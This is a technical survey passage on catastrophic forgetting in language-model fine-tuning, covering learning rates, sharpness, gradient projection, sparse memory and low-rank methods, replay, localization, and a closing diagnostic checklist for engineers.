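On chemistry, giving up 2.2 points of new learning preserved 7.1 points of old ability. Law is the exception, because when Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on bar exam questions while self-distillation gained 18.5. So tuning doesn't remove every advantage of learning from the model's own answers.

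*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) reports another case where gentler training didn't preserve general performance. Its "Low-SFT" baseline, presumably SFT with a low learning rate, trains models on artificial mathematics problems. At all three model sizes, scores on the problems rose from below 25% to at least 93%, but general performance fell by about 8 points.

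Choosing the right settings may also require old data. Joshi and colleagues chose theirs by testing the old abilities directly. They looked for a warning sign they could measure using only the new task, but neither the training loss nor how far the weights had moved clearly separated the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others.

In their experiments, most of the loss was on tasks where the model had to write an answer, such as coding or following instructions. Multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. They suggest testing the same ability in both formats, which could show how much of the apparent forgetting is lost access to abilities the model still has.

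### What smaller steps can't fix

A lower learning rate can't make up for missing old data. In the two-fact memory, training on the new fact ends at the same weights whether it takes one large step or many small ones, and those weights no longer produce the old answer.

Marek and colleagues saw a similar limit in 6-million-parameter language models. They pretrained the models to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them at different learning rates to the same loss on Spanish. Lowering the rate reduced forgetting up to a point, after which halving it only doubled the number of steps. Replay reduced forgetting even at high rates, so it also made training faster.

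Networks with more than one layer have a second source of forgetting, which smaller steps do reduce. Rofin and colleagues show how by examining individual updates in OLMo 1B. As they increased the size of an update, the model's representations rotated roughly in proportion, but the loss fell by less and less, so larger steps caused more rotation for the same improvement.

A simple quadratic loss gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose a step of size α lowers the loss by α − cα²/2, where c is the curvature, and rotates the representation by α units:

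| Step size α | Curvature c | Loss reduction | Rotation per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

Higher curvature has the same effect as a larger step. Rofin and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 100 inputs in which some features mattered only for the old task. The network fitted the new data almost perfectly with both large and small steps, but large steps erased more of the old features.

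The comparisons between learning rates hold the *training* loss equal. They don't show that the models would perform equally well on new examples, so they can't show how much new learning a lower rate prevents.

### When more pretraining makes forgetting worse

The third row of the table also suggests why a better pretrained model can be more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that fine-tuning did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. As Rofin and colleagues describe it, a copy of a model saved later in pretraining could start out better than an earlier one and end up worse after the same fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues called this catastrophic overtraining.

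One explanation is that a model has less spare capacity once it has learned more. Rofin and colleagues propose another, based on sharpness, the highest curvature of the loss in any direction. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay near that level, because training becomes unstable beyond it. Developers usually lower η toward the end of pretraining, which raises this limit and allows the model to settle in a sharper region. Fine-tuning then starts from weights where a step of a given size does more harm.

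Measuring sharpness exactly takes too much computation for a large model, but it can be estimated by adding small random changes to the weights and recording how much the predictions change. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, which kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, this estimate stayed flat and then rose steeply when the learning rate fell. Forgetting in SmolLM3 also jumped at that point. If the model had been forgetting only because it was running out of capacity, forgetting should have increased throughout the long period when the learning rate was constant.

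The timing doesn't completely rule out capacity as the explanation, because lowering the learning rate can also help a model fit its data more closely. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Marek and colleagues emphasise capacity, but among their small models with the same pretraining loss, those pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less. These models had learned English equally well, so the difference in forgetting probably came from how they had learned it.

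Both explanations can be right, but for different models. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning or flatter pretrained models should help when sharpness is the problem. They can't help a saturated model, which in Marek and colleagues' experiments kept getting worse at one language as it improved at the other, even with replay.

### Whether larger models avoid the problem

Early results on scale were encouraging. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer reported in *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022) that larger pretrained networks forgot less when they learned new image classes in sequence, and that more pretraining data also reduced forgetting. The work on overtraining complicates the finding about data.

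The benefit of model size has held up better. Marek and colleagues compared language models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones forgot less, both with and without replay, but replay made more difference than size. Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and found the same pattern as in the 7-billion-parameter version, with catastrophic forgetting at aggressive training settings and little or none at gentler ones that produced similar gains. A larger model may have more combinations of weights that preserve old knowledge, but training may not reach them.

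## Designing interventions from the mechanisms

Training on new data alone often fails to reach weights that also preserve old knowledge, and each mechanism of forgetting suggests a different remedy. If overlapping inputs cause the damage, training can remove the overlapping part of each update, as *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does when editing facts. If the damage occurs because new facts reuse old weights, training can change only weights that old text rarely uses, as *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The table lists these two methods alongside the main interventions other researchers have tested.

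| Mechanism | Intervention | Test | Cost to new learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new inputs overlap | Project updates away from old inputs | Fang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, 2,000 edits: score on neighbouring facts fell from 89% to 68%, against 52% for a similar method without projection | None: 99% of edits worked, against 66% |
| New facts reuse old weights | Train only rarely used memory slots | Lin and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters: old score fell by 11%, against 89% | None found |
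| Forgetting follows a few output directions | Spectral regulariser | Hidekel and Raviv, MNIST: forgetting of 11 points, against nearly 100 | Some |
| A common shift hides old facts | Remove the top singular direction | Palit and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B, real products: old recall rose from 73% to 88% | New recall fell from 46% to 25% |
| Absent tokens' output embeddings drift | Raise Adam's ε in the output layer | Han and colleagues, up to 12 billion parameters: 39–68% less forgetting | None on average |
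| Noise accumulates in the weights | Pull toward the pretrained weights | Luo and colleagues, artificial grammar: old features stayed readable | Unclear |
| Early steps block access to old facts | Freeze the bottom layers | Zheng and colleagues, invented biographies: old recall of 44%, against 11% | None there, but freezing six layers hurt fact editing |
| Training answers are unlike the model's own | On-policy training | Chen, Razin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles: no average loss, against 36 points | None there, but the model must already get some answers right |
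| The new loss ignores old data | Replay, including self-generated text | Marek and colleagues, four small tasks: no forgetting | Extra compute, and less learning in saturated models |

The rows use different models, data and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A successful intervention is weak evidence for the mechanism that motivated it if it would also work under other explanations. Replay, for example, should reduce forgetting almost regardless of what causes it.

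### Removing the harmful part of an update

In the two-fact memory, training on the new fact changed the weights by −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −1.28). Only the first component lies along the old key, k₁ = (1, 0). Gradient projection removes that component and keeps (0, −1.28), so the old answer stays at exactly 1.

The new answer is now 0.6 − 1.28 × 0.8 = −0.42 instead of −1, because the projection also removed part of the correction. Each further projected step removes 64% of the remaining error, so the weights converge to (1, −2), which fits both facts.

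For a full weight matrix, the rule is

ΔW ← ΔW(I − UUᵀ)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected input directions. If an old input x lies in that span, (I − UUᵀ)x = 0, so the update doesn't change the matrix's output for x.

Projection makes learning harder when the keys are similar. Here the weights moved 2 units instead of 1.6. If the keys had a cosine of 0.99, the weights would have to move about 14 units. If the keys were identical, no projected update could teach the new answer. Projection also blocks helpful transfer, since it prevents movement along k₁ even when that movement would improve an old answer the model hasn't fully learned.

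### How projection methods find the protected directions

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores the gradients of the network's outputs on old examples with respect to all the weights. It then removes the components along those gradients from each new update. OGD uses output gradients because loss gradients are close to zero on well-learned tasks. But each output gradient has one number per weight, so storing 1,000 gradients for a model with one billion weights would take about 4 terabytes at 32-bit precision.

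Stored gradients also become outdated as the weights change. The three-weight network from the kernel discussion, with output a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), shows this. Without protection, its old output rose from 1 to 1.27. OGD would store the old output's gradient, (1, 1, 0), and force a and b₁ to move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their product, the old output, would still drift from 1 to 0.97.

*A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how gradient projection memory (GPM) and a similar method, Adam-NSCL, keep each layer's updates orthogonal to the inputs that old data produced there. Knowing the inputs is enough because, under the rule ΔW = −η δxᵀ, an update to a matrix always lies along the inputs present during training. To find which directions to protect, an engineer runs old data through the model, averages xxᵀ at each layer, and selects the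 directions in which the old inputs vary most.

The average stays the same size however many examples go into it, and *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) updates it after every task, so there is no need to keep the old data. In the three-weight network, this method would freeze a and b₁ and lower b₂ to −1, which makes both answers exactly right. It protects more than OGD but leaves less room for new learning.

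O-LoRA applies the same idea to adapters. LoRA adds a product BA to each frozen matrix, and the rows of A are the input directions the adapter responds to. O-LoRA treats the A matrices from earlier tasks as a summary of the directions those tasks used, and penalises overlap between the old A matrices and the new one. It needs the old adapters but no old examples. It doesn't directly protect what the model learned in pretraining, because no adapter summarises the directions pretraining used.

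*Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) estimates the missing pre-training gradients. In its tests on Qwen3-8B, average forgetting across three task orders was 8.7 points for LoRA, 7.9 for O-LoRA and 5.4 for the new method. On MMLU, average forgetting was 5.2, 4.6 and 1.9 points, respectively. O-LoRA's small advantage over plain LoRA is consistent with the view that separating adapters from one another does not prevent most of the forgetting.

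Null-space knowledge editing protects stored facts in a feed-forward matrix. Fang and colleagues collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute K₀K₀ᵀ. They keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 and use them to build a projector P. Projecting a weight update Δ with P leaves the matrix's outputs for the collected keys nearly unchanged (ΔPK₀ ≈ 0). They then fit the new facts using only the kept directions and penalize changes to facts from earlier edits.

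The claim that preserved knowledge is provably unchanged holds only if PK₀ is exactly zero. The 100,000 sampled keys far outnumber a layer's dimensions, so they could span the whole space and leave no exact null space. The cut-off makes room for edits by leaving weakly used directions unprotected. The sample also can't include every fact, which may be why the score on neighbouring facts still fell by more than 20 points.

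### When the protected space runs out

Each independent input direction that a method protects leaves one fewer for learning. In a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, a method can protect at most 4,096 independent inputs exactly, and protecting that many prevents the layer from learning anything. Practical methods protect only the most heavily used directions, which leaves room for new learning but means that updates can overwrite some old knowledge.

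Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, looked for this limit by making up to 10,000 edits in four models. They reproduced the original edit success at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, success was 48–49% in every model, which is about what guessing would give, because an edit counts as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the original one. They suggest the null space may have become saturated. However, simple saturation can't explain why success in GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, or why Llama-3-8B had partly recovered. The text generated by their edited models was also incoherent at 2,000 edits, possibly because of a fault in the released code.

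The method failed on Gemma-2-2B, where only 45% of edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan point to an extra normalisation step after the feed-forward block. That step could invalidate the calculation of what the edit should write. It can't undo the protection, because normalising an unchanged output gives the same result.

Protecting each neuron separately restricts its updates in fewer directions. In a layer with ReLU activations, a neuron outputs zero for any token that leaves it below its threshold, so small changes to its weights don't affect that token. Zhang and colleagues therefore protect each neuron only on the tokens that activate it. In OPT-1.3B, the median neuron was active on 11 of 2,048 old tokens. Protecting that neuron exactly requires at most 11 directions, while a shared set of protected directions has to cover every token that activates any neuron.

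The method caused less forgetting than Adam-NSCL at all six sizes tested, by a factor that grew from 1.1 to 4.3, with the same number of protected directions per neuron. The guarantee doesn't cover inactive neurons that an update switches on, although switching them on caused far less change with projection than without it. The larger limitation is that many recent models use smooth activations, which are rarely exactly zero.

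Projection can also fail by protecting the wrong directions. It barely helped in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiments, where the harmful direction varied between runs. The benefit was also small in *Brainstacks* (2026), which trains a separate adapter for each subject on TinyLlama. After training on code, the loss on old chat data was 1.477 with projection and 1.507 without it. After training on mathematics, the gap was larger, with losses of 1.778 and 1.839.

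### Training only a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning limits which weights can change, but not the direction of the change. Lin and colleagues pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of one million slots replaced one feed-forward block. Each slot has a key and a value. At every token, each of four heads retrieves the values of the 32 slots whose keys match best.

Training every slot that the new data retrieved still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as syntax. The researchers therefore scored each slot by

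(its share of retrievals in the current batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the number of background batches of general text, here 1,000, and n is how many of those batches used the slot. A slot that receives 1% of the new retrievals but appears in every background batch scores zero. One that receives 0.1% and appears in nine background batches scores about 0.0046, so it trains first.

The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts, updating at most 500 slots at each step. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 11%, compared with 71% for a model trained with LoRA and 89% for one trained with full fine-tuning. Neither of those models learned more of the new facts.

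Part of the gap comes from the optimiser, since the sparse method used plain gradient descent and the others used AdamW. But the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW, and plain gradient descent made the other two learn less. A more serious limitation is that the sparse method needs a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models and reports little forgetting on factual questions, and a balance between learning and retention that varies by task.

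### Low-rank adapters and LoKI

LoRA restricts an update to a few directions per matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) reports that LoRA both learns and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) also found that LoRA often lagged behind other methods on the new tasks.

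A low-rank update can still overwrite old representations, because low rank limits how many directions change, not which ones. The step that overwrote the old answer in the two-fact memory had rank one, and the common shift in Palit and colleagues' simple memory also has rank one.

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tries to choose weights that are safer to update. It estimates how much each row of a feed-forward block's output matrix contributes to answers on MMLU, then trains the rows that contribute least, with the same number in every layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to call software functions about as well with this method as with LoRA (58.9% against 58.3%). Its scores on six general tests fell by an average of 1.2% with LoKI and 16.1% with LoRA.

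Their control experiment, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, casts doubt on the explanation. Training the least important 10% of rows, with the same number taken from each layer, lowered the general scores by 8.9%. Without that constraint, the scores fell by 30.5% when the least important rows were trained and by 39.0% when the most important were. Spreading the changes across layers therefore mattered more than avoiding important rows. The experiment did not include a comparison with randomly chosen rows spread equally across layers.

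The rows LoKI trains also don't correspond well to stored memories. In the usual account of a feed-forward block, each column of the output matrix holds one memory's content, while each row sets a single coordinate of the residual stream. Training 30% of the rows caused less forgetting than training 10%, but larger quotas also came with lower learning rates, which could explain the difference.

### Choosing between attention and feed-forward weights

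Zhu and colleagues compared parts of models that answer questions about images. They trained each model on five skills, one after another, including counting objects and reading clocks, and tested it on eight other benchmarks. The table gives changes in percentage points for LLaVA-OneVision.

| Weights trained in the language model | New skills | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All | +31.8 | −23.3 |
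| Feed-forward blocks | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward blocks, output matrix frozen | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Freezing a block's output matrix preserves the vectors the block can write into the residual stream, but training can still change when the block writes them. With the matrix frozen, the model still learned nearly as much. The same pattern held in two other models, although in LLaVA-NeXT both restricted methods still lost about 8 points on the other benchmarks.

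Much of the forgetting looked like a bias in the answers. After learning to count, models whose feed-forward blocks had been trained gave number words a higher probability even when describing pictures, and this bias had a rank correlation of 0.84 with forgetting. Some of the lost performance returned when the models learned the next skill, which would be unlikely if training had erased the old ability.

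Training only attention isn't always the right choice. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, it taught the model almost no new facts. A model may be able to learn a skill by using its existing knowledge differently, but it has to store new information to learn an arbitrary fact.

### Why replay works

Replay adds the old examples' gradient to the new one. For one old and one new answer, the kernel rule becomes

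Δf_old ≈ −η (K_on e_new + λ K_oo e_old)

Here e_new and e_old are the errors on the new and old examples, K_on is the kernel between the two examples, K_oo is the old example's kernel with itself, and λ is the weight on replay. At first e_old is zero, so replay has no effect. As soon as learning the new fact changes the old answer, e_old grows and the replay term pushes the answer back.

In the two-fact memory, replay means training on both facts together. With equal weight and very small steps, it lowers the old answer from 1 to 0.62 before the answer recovers. The weights end at (1, −2), the same place that projection reaches. Projection keeps the old answer fixed throughout, but it requires the right directions in advance, while replay finds them from the errors. If no weights fit both facts, replay settles at a compromise where the two gradients balance.

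The same rule explains when a few replayed examples can protect many others. Correcting one old fact helps another if the kernel between them is large and both have moved in the same direction, as in a common shift. It helps much less when each fact has moved differently. This fits the result in Palit and colleagues' simple memory, where replaying a few old facts reduced the collapse of the others more than their slow erosion.

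Replay also leaves some forgetting that other methods can reduce. Han and colleagues removed 79.8% of the forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B during training on Korean by combining replay with a higher ε in the output layer.

### Does locating a mechanism show where to intervene?

Many of these methods assume that finding where a model stores something shows which weights to change or protect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name, restores the original activity in a few layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then edited each fact at different layers.

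The tracing result was almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). One reason this can happen is that layers add to a shared stream, so an edit can outweigh a stored fact without changing the weights that hold it.

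However, the experiment left little variation for localization to predict. Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that one layer. Making a model give a new answer is also easier than making it lose the old one. In a variant of the task that closely matched the tracing procedure, tracing did correlate with edit success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

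*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the method of localization matters. Tracing the output tends to find components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, and after edits there, the model can still retrieve the fact in other ways. Edits to the components that look the fact up were more robust to changes in how the question was asked. However, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that the best possible interventions at random attention heads often work as well as those at the heads a localization method picked. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the behavior is localized where the edit was made.

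Locations may also change during training, which *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained only layers 24–31 of a Qwen model to correct an agent's mistakes, using 3.3 million trainable weights instead of 15 million. This approach was slightly less effective at correcting mistakes and caused a smaller loss of old ability, but the benefit varied across five model families. Comparing training a few layers with training all of them also can't separate the effect of location from the effect of training fewer weights.

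To reduce forgetting, locating the update that causes the damage is more useful than locating the old knowledge, which may be stored far from that update. Freezing experiments locate the update directly, and Han and colleagues used them to design an intervention that also worked in larger models. These experiments support localization better than an attribution score does, because freezing a location already tests an intervention there.

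### Preventing damage or repairing it

Projection, freezing, replay and a higher ε all act during training. Repair can be done afterwards, once someone knows what the model has lost, but by then the model has adapted to the damage. This may be why Han and colleagues had so little success editing output embeddings after training, although Palit and colleagues did restore many old facts by editing along one direction.

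Retraining only on old data similarly damages what the model learned from the new data. In the two-fact memory, relearning the old fact after it has been overwritten gives the weights (1, −1.28). The old answer is right again, but the new one has moved from −1 to −0.42. Training on the two facts together would correct both answers.

A restored score doesn't show that the model has returned to its earlier state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that reverse fine-tuning can restore an alignment score without restoring the original distributions of responses, and that later training can expose the difference. Repair works best when the model still has the knowledge but can't access it, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments with biographies. If the knowledge is gone, the engineer needs the old data or a copy of the old weights.

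### A diagnostic sequence

An engineer could combine these results as follows. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence.

1. Save the original weights and measure old abilities in several formats, including written answers. Tests on 7-billion-parameter models show that a change of format can reveal or hide forgetting.
2. Tune the learning rate and batch size on old and new tasks together. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and it often removed most of the loss.
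3. Count how much of the old vocabulary is rare in the new data. If the share is high, raise ε in the output layer. The change in ε has worked in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but the count has been compared with forgetting for only three kinds of data.
4. If an old ability still declines, retrain a copy of the model on half of the old questions and test it on the other half. This worked for invented biographies. Its value for choosing a remedy is untested.
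5. Plot the loss of old knowledge over time. A sudden early collapse suggests a common shift, which a little replay may reduce, while a slow decline suggests erosion or drift. The evidence for this distinction comes from small transformers and one pretrained model, and nobody appears to have used it to choose a remedy.
6. In short runs, freeze equal numbers of weights in different parts of the model and measure both retention and new learning. Han and colleagues tested this in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Protect the part that reduces forgetting at the lowest cost.
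7. Add replay, with a penalty on changes to the model's old predictions. If every penalty strength still trades old ability against new, try a larger model. Marek and colleagues found this sign of limited capacity in a model with 6 million parameters, but its reliability in large models is untested.
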